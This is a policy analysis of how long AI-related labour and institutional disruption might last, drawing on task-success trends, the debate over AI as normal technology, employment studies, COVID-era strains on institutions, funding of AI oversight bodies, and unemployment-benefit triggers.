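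Across all models, 60% of answers were usable without edits, about 50% matched the average worker, and 27% were better. The success rate fell only slightly as tasks got longer, from 60% to about 53% for a task that takes a person ten times as long. When the researchers re-analysed METR's earlier data, they found a decline about four times as steep, which would lower the rate from 60% to 34%.

This difference matters more for planning than the doubling time does. The statistical model measures progress in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that AI succeeds at a task. Going from 20% to 80% success requires a rise of about 2.8. With METR's doubling time and the steeper decline, the log-odds on any given task rise by about 1.1 a year. With the MIT team's figures, they rise by only about 0.36 a year, even though the MIT team's doubling time is shorter.

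| | METR's tasks | The MIT team's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time for task length | 3.6 months | 2.7 months |
| Success on a task ten times as long as one with 60% success | 34% | 53% |
| Time for AI to go from 20% to 80% success on a given task | about 2.6 years | about 7.7 years |

The last two rows are rough calculations, and those for METR's tasks combine its latest rate of progress with a decline estimated from older data. Still, neither onset takes only months. The pattern may differ by type of work. METR's earlier tasks were mostly software and research problems with clear answers, while the MIT tasks were open-ended and came from across the economy. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also had models design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

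The MIT team gave the models all the information they needed and asked for at most 700 words, so the test left out work that involves searching files or going back and forth with colleagues. It also measured what AI can do, not what employers use it for. If the trend continues, models will do most of these tasks acceptably 88 to 97% of the time by 2030. The researchers consider this a fast scenario because computing power may not keep growing at the same rate.

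### Reasons to expect a longer disruption

Mertens and colleagues think the gradual pattern gives governments several years to prepare. It also leaves workers fewer jobs to move into, because AI is improving at nearly all text-based work at once. In their data, AI's failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that rate, if someone spent two years retraining for another office job, AI would fail at that job's tasks about 40 to 47% less often by the end of the course than at the start. AI would also improve substantially while a regulator spent three years writing a rule.

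Fast automation can also make the harm last longer. Suppose an occupation has to shrink by half, careers last forty years and workers' ages are evenly spread, so 2.5% of the original workforce retires each year. If the change takes twenty years, employers can make the whole cut by not replacing people who retire. If it takes five years, only 12.5% of the workforce retires in time and another 37.5% lose their jobs. Past layoffs reduced long-serving workers' earnings for many years, so the faster change could leave many people worse off for the rest of their careers. The slower change mainly hurts young people, who can't get into the occupation.

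AI will probably change physical and regulated work later than other work. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers had to prove they were safe on real roads before expanding their use. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the people involved know the problems this causes.

If AI reaches different sectors at different times, the whole disruption will last longer than any part of it:

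total length = time between the first and last sector's start + length of the last sector's disruption.

If disruption lasts ten years in each sector and the starting dates are spread over twenty, the whole disruption lasts thirty years. AT&T's automation was also staggered, city by city.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI could matter as much as electricity, but expect its effects to take decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains the four steps in their account:

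1. Researchers invent a method, such as a new way of training models.
2. Companies build products with it.
3. People and firms start to use the products.
4. Organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them.

Each step can go only so fast, and the earlier steps need lessons from the later ones, so better models can't remove the delays by themselves. Safety is one cause of delay. An AI tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed staff with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as reoffending, and found that most organisations still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

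Counts of AI users can also mislead. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that people have good reason to feel that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, because everyone gets each new ability immediately and has to decide whether to use it, even though changing how they work still takes years.

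AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. Doctors and lawyers began using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to buy anything. The reply also notes that teenagers learn to drive in months, so self-driving cars may have taken a long time to develop because current AI learns inefficiently, which could improve.

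Part of the disagreement is about how much people use AI now. AI Futures cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Different samples and questions probably explain much of the gap.

The deeper disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. AI Futures expects this to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that can overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles lie outside the technology, so a better design can't remove them. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to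 work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" that happens, and argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The two teams agree more than their titles suggest. In their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), they agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can. They also agree that AI that capable would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

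New models should spread fastest at AI companies, which have skilled users and little regulation. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed about 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, the task length implied by benchmark scores was 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times what Google measured. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag the benchmarks by about a year and a half, but Naam found that the gap grew between June and October. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the gap between test performance and real use, though a few months of data from two companies can't settle whether the lag will be years or decades.

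Other writers also expect slow change. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) thinks AI will reshape jobs over years and probably decades, as "a very long sequence of irregularly staggered occasionally-rapid transitions". Individual roles might change quickly while the economy changes slowly. Berger doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment on the scale of 2009–13 for longer than that slump lasted. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, describes the present as the first five years of a fifty-year spread of AI.

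| Source | What has to happen | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | AI starts to improve itself | Within 2 to 10 years |
| Mertens and colleagues | AI does text-based tasks almost perfectly, at average-worker quality | Perhaps by 2035, if the trend continues |
| Berger | Jobs change, one role after another | Years, probably decades |
| AI as Normal Technology | Firms, laws and habits adapt | Decades |
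| Lambert | AI spreads through society | About 50 years |

These estimates don't all conflict. AI could do office tasks almost perfectly by 2035 while firms were still reorganising around it in 2060.

### What has happened to jobs so far?

AI has not yet had a large effect on total employment. In an October 2025 report for the Yale Budget Lab, Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues compared how fast the mix of American occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed during earlier waves of technology. The mix had shifted only about one percentage point more than at the same stage of the internet's spread, and some of the shift had begun in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Kinder's "messy middle" may still lie ahead, but it had not shown up in these data.

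Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations that AI could affect, including software development, journalism and customer support, and linked their answers to records of their pay. By the end of 2024, AI users had saved about 3% of their time on average, but AI had not changed average earnings or hours by more than 1%.

The clearest warning sign is in young people's employment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) studied the payroll records of millions of American workers. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to help them do it.

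Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger (2025) reached a similar result with data on about 285,000 American firms. As Leicht feared, firms that adopted generative AI employed fewer junior staff from 2023 onwards than comparable firms that didn't, mostly because they hired less rather than because they laid people off.

Critics point to other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm, but this can't rule out a shock that made firms cut young programmers in particular. Berger thought in October 2026 that AI probably explained some, but not all, of the unemployment among young graduates. Software developers' share of American employment had also risen over the previous year, although AI has changed their work more than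 almost anyone's. That doesn't refute the payroll study, since the total number of developers can grow while firms hire fewer beginners.

The Danish and American studies use data that end in 2024 or 2025, before most of the recent speed-up that METR measured. They are evidence against a large disruption already being under way, but they provide little evidence about how long one would last. Steam and electricity also had small effects at first, but so do technologies that never cause much disruption. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Evidence from the next few years should test at least that forecast.

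### Which past disruptions fit AI best?

None of the historical reference classes fits every kind of AI disruption, so a planner should match each class to a particular kind of harm.

Banking crises closely fit one AI scenario, in which AI investment collapses and leaves banks and other lenders with heavy losses. The median recovery time of 6.5 years would then be a reasonable starting point. Banking crises fit automation less well. A restaurant that closed for lack of credit can reopen after the crisis and hire another cook, because people still want cooks. When a machine replaces a skill, demand for that skill may never return. The initial shock of a banking crisis also ends, while AI would keep improving during the recovery. Both differences suggest that estimates based on banking crises would be too short for job losses from AI.

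**Epidemics** are a better match for attacks on software. Viruses and malicious programs both copy themselves and arrive in waves, and attackers can find new flaws much as a virus can produce new variants. But a software patch permanently fixes its flaw wherever someone installs it, while immunity often fades. Governments can also order a company to stop offering a model, which they can't do with a virus. Past epidemics are little help in estimating how long a disruption would last, since they range from a few years for COVID-19 to decades for polio. They are also a poor guide to job losses, because deadly epidemics make workers scarce.

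Past disruptions from technology and trade are the closest match for job losses from AI, because in both a cheaper substitute reduced the value of a skill. The IMF (2025) notes that steam, electricity and computers, like AI, required firms to reorganise.

Disruption from AI would differ from past disruptions mainly in how many kinds of work it affects. When automatic switches replaced telephone operators, young women could still become typists. AI may also reach the jobs that displaced workers would normally move into, which would make the disruption longer than most past ones. Software also spreads faster than earlier technologies, which would shorten the disruption, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

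Lambert considers Engels' pause in British wages a possible analogue for AI, but the causes could differ. Allen blamed that pause partly on a shortage of capital at a time when capital couldn't easily replace workers. Employers want AI largely because it can replace workers, so accumulating more capital wouldn't necessarily end a wage pause caused by AI.

A defensible estimate for the total length of disruption from job losses is ten to forty years. The lower end assumes a single wave of losses. AI might take three to eight years to go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at an occupation's tasks, and many of the people it displaced could still be worse off ten years later, as displaced telephone operators were. The upper end assumes that sectors change one after another and that firms reorganise about as slowly as they did for electricity. Constant software repair could last only a few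 years if the supply of serious flaws shrinks, or it could continue indefinitely. Total employment might not be disrupted at all, even if many individuals lost a great deal.

Past disruptions are weak evidence of how long one from AI would last, and the estimate depends too much on which class of disruptions is used. Of the hundred banking crises, 27% lasted more than ten years. For disruptions from technology and trade, the share might be 90%, but that is a guess based on a handful of cases.

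| Weight on technology and trade | Chance that AI job disruption lasts more than ten years |
|---|---|
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 80% | 77% |

Even the 90% figure is probably too high, because most mild cases have been forgotten. If AI begins to improve itself, all three classes become much weaker guides, since no past machine designed its own successors.

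## What wears institutions down during a long disruption?

If disruption from AI lasts ten years or more, health services, courts and regulators will need institutional endurance, the ability to keep doing their jobs adequately through years of strain. An institution can lose this ability without closing, as its work gets slower or worse. Some of the best measurements of endurance come from COVID-19, because it strained many institutions at once for about three years.

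### Staff

Of about 150,000 people who worked for American state and local public health agencies in 2017, 46% had left by 2021. McDill (2023), in *Nearly half of all state and local public health employees left their jobs*, reports this figure from a study led by JP Leider of the University of Minnesota. The share who left was 74% among staff aged 35 or under and 77% among those who had been there for five years or less.

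McDill calls this a mass exodus that the pandemic accelerated, but the acceleration looks modest. Losing 46% of staff over four years is about 14% a year, compared with nearly 13% a year between 2014 and 2017, when about a third left. The four-year average could hide a burst of resignations in 2020 and 2021. But Leider, Shah and colleagues found that the share of staff considering leaving rose only from 28% in 2017 to 30% in 2021, and the share planning to retire fell from 23% to 20%, though some of the unhappiest people had probably left before the second survey.

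Turnover was much worse in some places. *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic* counts 51 local health officials who left their posts between March 2020 and August 2021. They came from 41 of the state's 105 counties, most of them rural.

Wei, Goodman and Bather (2025), in *Aggregated 50-State, Regional, and State-Level Trends*, used government payroll surveys and found that state and local health employment rose from about 201,600 in 2019 to 206,500 in 2023. Their count includes ambulance crews and mental health staff, so it can hide losses in particular offices. For example, *Enumeration of the Public Health Workforce in New York State* reports that local health departments there lost staff between 2019 and 2021. But if the national count is roughly right, agencies replaced most of the people who left, and the main loss was experience. The de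 Beaumont Foundation, whose chief executive worked on the Leider study, quotes the study team on the loss of "institutional knowledge during a health crisis".

### Public compliance

Many institutions also need the public to cooperate. In 2020, officials worried about "pandemic fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions and stop following them. Some British officials used it as a reason to delay the first lockdown.

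*Pandemic fatigue?*, a January 2021 opinion article by Reicher and Drury, argues that this was a misreading. About 90% of people in Britain were still following the rules on hygiene, distancing and masks most of the time, but only about 18% of those who were supposed to self-isolate after infection or contact with an infected person did so. Reicher and Drury attribute this to practical obstacles, because isolating takes money, space and someone to do the shopping. In the first lockdown, the poorest people were six times more likely to leave home than the richest, but equally motivated to stay in. In New York, where the city offered money, hotel rooms and pet care, as many as 95% isolated, though that figure rests partly on a private message from one of the mayor's advisers.

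International data from March to December 2020 give fatigue more support. In surveys from 14 countries, after allowing for how strict the rules were, self-reported distancing fell by about 15% within six months and then recovered slightly. Phone records from 124 countries show a larger change. Time spent at home rose when the first restrictions arrived, but about 44% of that increase had disappeared six months later. Mask-wearing, which was less of a burden than distancing or staying home, became more common throughout the period.

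These findings are compatible with Reicher and Drury's, since most people can keep following a rule but follow it less closely than before. Later research supports the existence of fatigue. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* used surveys of more than 34,000 people in Denmark and Germany, in which those who felt more fatigue reported following the recommendations less. In an experiment, fatigue also lowered people's intention to comply.

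*Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which people's acceptance of a lockdown depended mostly on its length and much less on the number of restrictions. No one has run a comparable test over ten years, so it is unclear whether compliance would keep falling or settle at a lower level.

Among 50 countries with suitable data, distancing declined more slowly where people trusted one another, while trust in institutions had almost no effect.

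### Attention and money

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", using American concern about pollution as the main example. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that somebody can fix the problem. Enthusiasm fades as people learn what a solution would cost and who benefits from leaving the problem unsolved. Eventually another issue replaces it, and public attention to the first returns only occasionally.

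Downs thought the cycle was most likely when a problem hurt a minority, came from arrangements that benefited many other people, and had stopped being exciting. Gradual job losses from AI could easily meet all three conditions.

In April 2020, 45% of Americans named the coronavirus when Gallup asked them for the country's most important problem. By the middle of 2022 the share was in the low single digits, although COVID-19 caused or contributed to about 245,000 American deaths that year.

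Budgets can also rise after an emergency and then shrink. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress sharply increased grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies. The grants fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic began. After inflation, that was a drop of about half. Governments can also move money from one emergency to the next. In 2016 the US government paid for much of its early response to the Zika virus with $510 million left over from Ebola funding.

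Cuts may come well after the shock that causes them. The American recession ended in 2009, but the number of state and local health employees per million people didn't start to fall until after 2011. By 2014 it had dropped from 653 to 597, and by 2023 it had recovered only to 618. When COVID-19 arrived, the workforce was still smaller, relative to the population, than it had been during the recession.

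Downs also noticed that organisations created at the height of public alarm usually outlive it. A new agency can therefore keep working on a problem after most people have lost interest, if it keeps its staff and budget.

### Postponed work

An institution can handle an emergency by putting off its ordinary work, but the work doesn't go away. England's National Health Service had about 4.6 million cases waiting for planned hospital treatment in February 2020. By May the list had shrunk to 3.8 million, because fewer people saw their doctors and were added to it. It then grew to nearly 7.8 million by September 2023, four months after the World Health Organization declared the COVID-19 emergency over. In mid-2025 it was still around 7.4 million.

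The waiting list grew by an average of about 74,000 cases a month between February 2020 and September 2023. Before the pandemic, hospitals completed roughly 1.4 million cases a month, so a shortfall of about 5% was enough to add more than three million cases in three and a half years. The list had already been growing for years before the pandemic, so COVID-19 doesn't explain the whole increase.

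Waiting times worsened even faster than the list grew. The number of cases waiting more than a year rose from about 1,600 in February 2020 to 436,000 in March 2021. Anyone judging by the length of the list in the first three months of the disruption would have thought the health service was catching up.

### Surge capacity and sustained capacity

Surge capacity is the extra work an institution can do for a short time, usually through overtime, borrowed staff and postponed jobs. Sustained capacity is the work it can do year after year while people leave and others replace them, and an institution can have little of it even when its surge capacity is high.

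*Workplace Perceptions and Experiences Related to COVID-19 Response Efforts Among Public Health Workers* found that 72% of American public health staff were working on the COVID-19 response in late 2021 and early 2022. Many of them would otherwise have been inspecting restaurants or running clinics. About half of the staff said they needed more or better-trained colleagues.

A small example shows how a comfortable margin can disappear. Suppose a team has 60 people, and 50 could handle its normal load, so it can cover 120% of that load. Each year it loses 5% more of its staff than it manages to replace. Its coverage after each year is the previous year's figure multiplied by 0.95:

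- Year 1: 114%
- Year 2: 108.3%
- Year 3: 102.9%
- Year 4: 97.7%

The team's coverage falls below 100% in its fourth year. An inspector who visited after two years would still find more staff than the team needed. In general, if the team loses a fraction x of its staff each year, its coverage after n years is 120% × (1 − x)^n.

| What happens each year | Year in which coverage first falls below 100% |
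|---|---|
| Net loss of 2% | 10 |
| Net loss of 5% | 4 |
| Net loss of 10% | 2 |
| Net loss of 5%, and the load grows by 5% | 2 |
| Net loss of 5% in the first year, 7% in the second, 9% in the third | 3 |

The last row represents a team in which each departure makes the job worse for those who remain, so more of them leave.

Filling every vacancy at once doesn't fully solve the problem if a new recruit does only half as much work as an experienced colleague in the first year. If 14% of staff leave each year, as in the American health agencies, the team's coverage falls from 120% to about 112% (120% × 0.93). If a third leave each year, it falls to exactly 100%, with no margin. This calculation excludes the time that experienced staff spend on training.

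### Slow threats that nobody owns

Some institutions wear down because nobody decides to deal with a slow problem. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, study what they call creeping crises. They start from an older classification, which sorts crises by how quickly they begin and end:

| | Ends quickly | Ends slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Begins quickly | Fast-burning | Long-shadow |
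| Begins slowly | Cathartic | Slow-burning, or creeping |

An acute disruption is a fast-burning crisis, while a prolonged one could be either a long-shadow crisis, like the Panic of 1907, or a creeping crisis, as gradual job losses from AI would be. Boin and colleagues define a creeping crisis as a threat to something society values or depends on. The threat develops over time, produces smaller incidents along the way, and gets uneven attention and too little action. Their examples include climate change and bacteria that resist antibiotics.

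Experts usually know about such threats for years. Politicians do little partly because each early incident looks manageable on its own. Officials deal with the incident, attention fades and the cause remains. It is like blaming a near miss at an airport on one inattentive controller when the underlying problem is too many flights.

Responsibility is also unclear. Risk managers handle agreed risks, and crisis managers handle declared crises, but a creeping crisis is neither. A politician who declares a crisis also takes responsibility for it, and voters will ask why nobody acted earlier. Sometimes society depends on whatever is causing the harm. The Dutch government earned a great deal from the Groningen gas field, where extraction had been causing small earthquakes since the early 1990s. The strongest came in 2012, but regular production didn't stop until 2023.

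Boin and colleagues warn that creeping crises can cause a "slow drip" loss of legitimacy for public institutions, since leaders cannot easily claim they had no time to act. The pandemic data give this idea limited support, because trust in institutions made little difference to how fast distancing declined. Lost trust could still matter in other ways, such as by making it harder to raise taxes or hire staff.

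In later work, the same three researchers recommend that governments:

- set up teams to look for slow threats across departments, with risk analysts, intelligence officers and people who know how to get politicians' attention;
- keep investigating after an incident until they know whether the underlying cause is gone;
- treat interventions as experiments, with a stated expectation that the results could disprove;
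- create legal powers for quick and massive intervention, under democratic control.

The first three suit a long disruption. The fourth is a form of surge capacity, which helps only if a single large intervention can remove the threat. That might be possible with a dangerous software flaw, but it is unlikely with AI that keeps taking over new kinds of work.

The definition of a creeping crisis also leaves out slow threats that governments handled well, because it counts a threat only if authorities have done too little about it. Researchers who study only creeping crises will therefore always find that governments do too little. Boin and colleagues accept that many slow threats fade on their own, and that a government that acts too early can lose the public's trust. Their case studies are better at explaining how neglect happens than at showing how common it is.

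### Institutions that lasted

Three long-lived institutions suggest what might help. The first is the US Federal Reserve, which dates from 1913. It earns interest on the bonds it holds, so it doesn't need an annual budget from Congress. When its costs exceeded its income from 2022 onwards, it built up more than $200 billion in losses and kept operating as normal. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a new president can't easily replace them all at once. Secure funding and long terms kept the Fed alive but didn't ensure that it did its job. It failed badly in the early 1930s, when it let thousands of banks collapse.

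The second is a campaign against river blindness that began in West Africa in 1974. Blackflies that breed in fast-flowing rivers spread the parasite that causes the disease. The adult worms can live in the body for more than ten years, so the planners knew they would have to spray the rivers for about two decades. Donors committed money in phases of about six years. The programme ended in 2002, after preventing an estimated 600,000 cases of blindness. Unusually for an institution, its founders designed it for a long job and knew roughly how long the job would take.

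The third example is Britain's food rationing, which the Ministry of Food ran through more than a thousand local offices. Rationing began in January 1940 and ended in July 1954, nine years after the war. People accepted it during the war partly because nearly everyone got the same basic rations. After the war, the ministry kept the system running but public support fell, especially when the government rationed bread for the first time in 1946. The Conservatives won the 1951 election after campaigning against controls.

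These institutions had different funding sources, but each had a fairly narrow job, and outsiders could tell whether that job was getting done. Much of the work was also routine. A new clerk could learn to issue ration books in days, and a new crew could learn to spray a river, so departures did less harm than they would in a team that depends on a few experts.

These three cases were chosen because they lasted, so they can't prove that these features made them last. At least one fund that was secure on paper did badly. In 2010 Congress created a permanent fund for preventing disease, which by law was to receive $2 billion a year from 2015. Congress cut it in 2012, and in 2015 it received less than half that amount.

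### Bodies that oversee AI

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Both began in late 2023 as AI safety institutes, and both have survived a change of government. Both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the UK institute would focus more on crime and security.

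| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers created it inside a government department, without a new law | Officials created it inside a standards agency, without a law of its own |
| Annual money | £66 million | About $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year |
| Length of funding | "Long-term resourcing commitments" | Yearly votes in Congress, plus a loan covering 2025 and 2026 |
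| Technical staff | More than 100 | About 50 if all the money went on staff (rough estimate) |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. Its budget is five or six times the American one, and it has been promised some money beyond the current year. A later government could still withdraw that promise, as Congress did with the disease prevention fund.

CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is in a weaker position. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the instructions that accompanied the 2026 budget, which give NIST "no less than" $55 million for its AI work but set only a maximum for CAISI, "up to" $10 million of that money.

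The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, which was spread over two years. If Congress provides another $10 million and there is no new loan, CAISI's budget would fall by a third in 2027. The think tank estimates that even a minimal version of the centre needs $26 million a year.

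If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, $15 million pays for 50 people and leaves nothing for computing. A cut to $10 million would reduce that to 33 people. If the present work needs at least 40, the centre would go from 125% of the staff it needs to about 83% in a single budget, without a gradual decline to warn anyone.

Some officials and lawmakers support more money for CAISI. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In April, members of the House asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

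Two draft bills in the U.S. House of Representatives from June 2026 would give the work a firmer legal basis. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan included a section on CAISI in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, and the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would add an AI centre to a 2020 law. A law would make it harder for a future administration to close CAISI, but Congress would still have to fund it.

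Neither body has the Federal Reserve's independent income, and their work is much less routine than issuing ration books. They also recruit from the same small group of specialists as the AI companies. The British institute's chief technology officer, for example, used to lead a team at OpenAI. If experienced staff leave for better-paid jobs while companies release more capable models each year, both bodies will be in the position of the team that lost its 20% margin in two years as its load grew and its staff shrank.

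## How can policy be designed when the length of a disruption is unknown?

When a government starts paying people during a disruption, or takes on new powers to deal with one, it has to decide when to stop. It can write an end date into the law, but that date depends on a forecast of how long the disruption will last, and such forecasts have often been too short. It can instead use a trigger, which starts or stops the measure when a statistic such as the unemployment rate crosses a set level. This avoids the need for a forecast, but it works only if the chosen statistic moves when people are being harmed.

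### Dates and conditions in US unemployment benefits

The United States has extended unemployment benefits both through an automatic trigger and through temporary laws. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. Since 1970 a permanent programme called Extended Benefits has added 13 or 20 weeks in states where unemployment is above a set level. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber explain in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that the levels are strict and that states can opt out of the easier ones, so the programme rarely switches on. Congress has therefore passed temporary extensions with end dates in every recession of the past forty years.

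The extension of US unemployment benefits that began in July 2008 was due to expire the following March. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Unemployment Compensation (EUC08)* (2014) lists 11 amendments before the programme ended in December 2013. Five times, the end date passed before Congress had agreed on a new one. The longest gap, in the summer of 2010, was 49 days. People received the missed payments later, but too late to cover rent due during the gap.

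Frequent renewals make a gap in benefits likely even if each renewal usually succeeds. The extra weeks of unemployment benefits also ended abruptly, with the maximum dropping from 67 to zero in January 2014, when unemployment was still above 6.5%.

The first end date set during the pandemic was even less realistic. In March 2020 Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit, but only until the end of July, when unemployment was still about 10%. The president then ordered a smaller supplement that lasted about six weeks, and Congress didn't agree on a new $300 supplement until late December. If the original law had continued the payments until unemployment fell below 6.5%, they would have run into early 2021 without a gap, though at a much higher cost. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), by the American workers' advocacy group NELP, treats the pandemic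 as a test of how the benefit system would handle mass job losses from AI.

Tying benefits to economic conditions can also shorten them. Under a law that took effect in 2012, Florida pays benefits for only 12 weeks when the state's unemployment rate is 5% or less, and adds a week for each half-point above that, up to 23 weeks. An accountant in Florida who loses a job to AI while statewide unemployment is that low gets only 12 weeks, even if no comparable job exists.

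It isn't clear that automatic triggers would have done better than Congress. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated 18 automatic designs for 2001 to 2015 and found that Congress's extensions covered about as many of the long-term unemployed as the more generous designs. The extensions also paid out more when jobs were hard to find than automatic designs with the same total cost, because a trigger that fires early starts payments while there are still plenty of vacancies. Congress can also act quickly, as it did in March 2020, when it passed the pandemic benefits before the unemployment figures had risen enough to set off the best-known trigger.

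The same economists still see good reasons to make extensions automatic. Workers can plan better if they know the rules, and Congress may not always act. Automatic extensions would also cost almost nothing extra, since Congress ends up paying for extensions anyway. But their comparison covers two recessions that were obvious to everyone in Washington. If Leicht is right that slow job losses never produce a dramatic month, Congress might not pass extensions at all.

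### Sahm's trigger

Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, designed a trigger that would react sooner. The Hamilton Project and Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019) summarises the proposal. Officials would compare the three-month average unemployment rate with its lowest level in the previous 12 months. If the average was at least 0.5 percentage points higher, every adult would get the same payment, plus half as much for each dependent child. The first year's payments would total 0.7% of GDP, or a little over $200 billion today.

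The proposal has no end date. If unemployment rises at least 2 points above its starting level, payments continue for a second year. After that they shrink as unemployment falls, and they stop once it is within 2 points of its starting level.

The Sahm rule trigger is good at detecting recessions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger*, it fired by the fourth month of each of the nine recessions since 1960. It also fired in 1976 without a recession, and again in July 2024, when the rise in unemployment was 0.53 percentage points and no recession followed within a year.

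Job losses from AI could easily stay below the threshold. If an occupation that employs 2% of all workers loses a fifth of its jobs, national unemployment rises by at most 0.4 percentage points. It rises that much only if the losses come at about the same time and none of those workers finds another job. The table gives this case and four others.

| What happens | Effect on national unemployment | Does the trigger fire? |
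|---|---|---|
| The occupation loses a fifth of its jobs at once | Up to 0.4 points | No |
| It loses the same jobs over five years | Up to 0.08 points a year | No |
| 1% of all workers lose their jobs to AI every year, and each takes six months on average to find work | About 0.4 points in the first year, levelling off at 0.5 | No |
| Unemployment creeps up by 0.4 points every year for ten years | 4 points | No |
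| Five such occupations each lose a fifth of their jobs within a few months | Up to 2 points | Yes, unless most people quickly find work |

In the third row, about a tenth of the workforce loses a job over ten years. In the fourth, unemployment rises from, say, 4% to 8%, as high as in many recessions. The trigger never fires because it compares unemployment only with the past year's. If officials compared the rate with its lowest point in the past five years, the trigger would fire after about 15 months, but harmless drifts would also set it off more often.

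Unemployment statistics also leave out much of the harm. Kinder's former semiconductor engineer counts as employed because he drives for Uber, and someone who gives up looking for work isn't counted as unemployed. Sahm built the trigger to detect recessions, so these gaps are a problem only if governments use it for another purpose.

Any trigger also needs trustworthy, regular data. In August 2025 the US president fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. A government shutdown that autumn stopped the bureau from collecting unemployment figures for October, so there is no rate for that month.

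### Triggers for single occupations

An alternative is to monitor each occupation separately. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, has proposed that the Department of Labor keep a list of occupations affected by automation. Laid-off workers in those occupations could qualify for help if they or a group also supplied information about how they lost their jobs.

Small occupations are hard to measure. In a survey that interviews a new random sample of 60,000 workers each year, an occupation with 2% of the workforce supplies about 1,200 of them. Chance alone would typically change that number by about 4% from one year to the next, so a drop of a fifth would stand out. An occupation with 0.1% of the workforce supplies only 60, and chance would typically change that number by about 18%, so officials couldn't distinguish a drop of a fifth from noise. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found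 a similar problem with state-level versions of Sahm's trigger, which often fired when unemployment was about to stay flat or fall.

Unemployment claims give faster information, and California now tracks them by occupation. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) found no significant rise in the share of claims from workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. But claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and were still elevated in May 2026. A policy trigger based on claims from all exposed workers would therefore not have activated, though one based on college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations might have. The lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* warns that the tracker cannot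 show whether AI caused any particular layoff.

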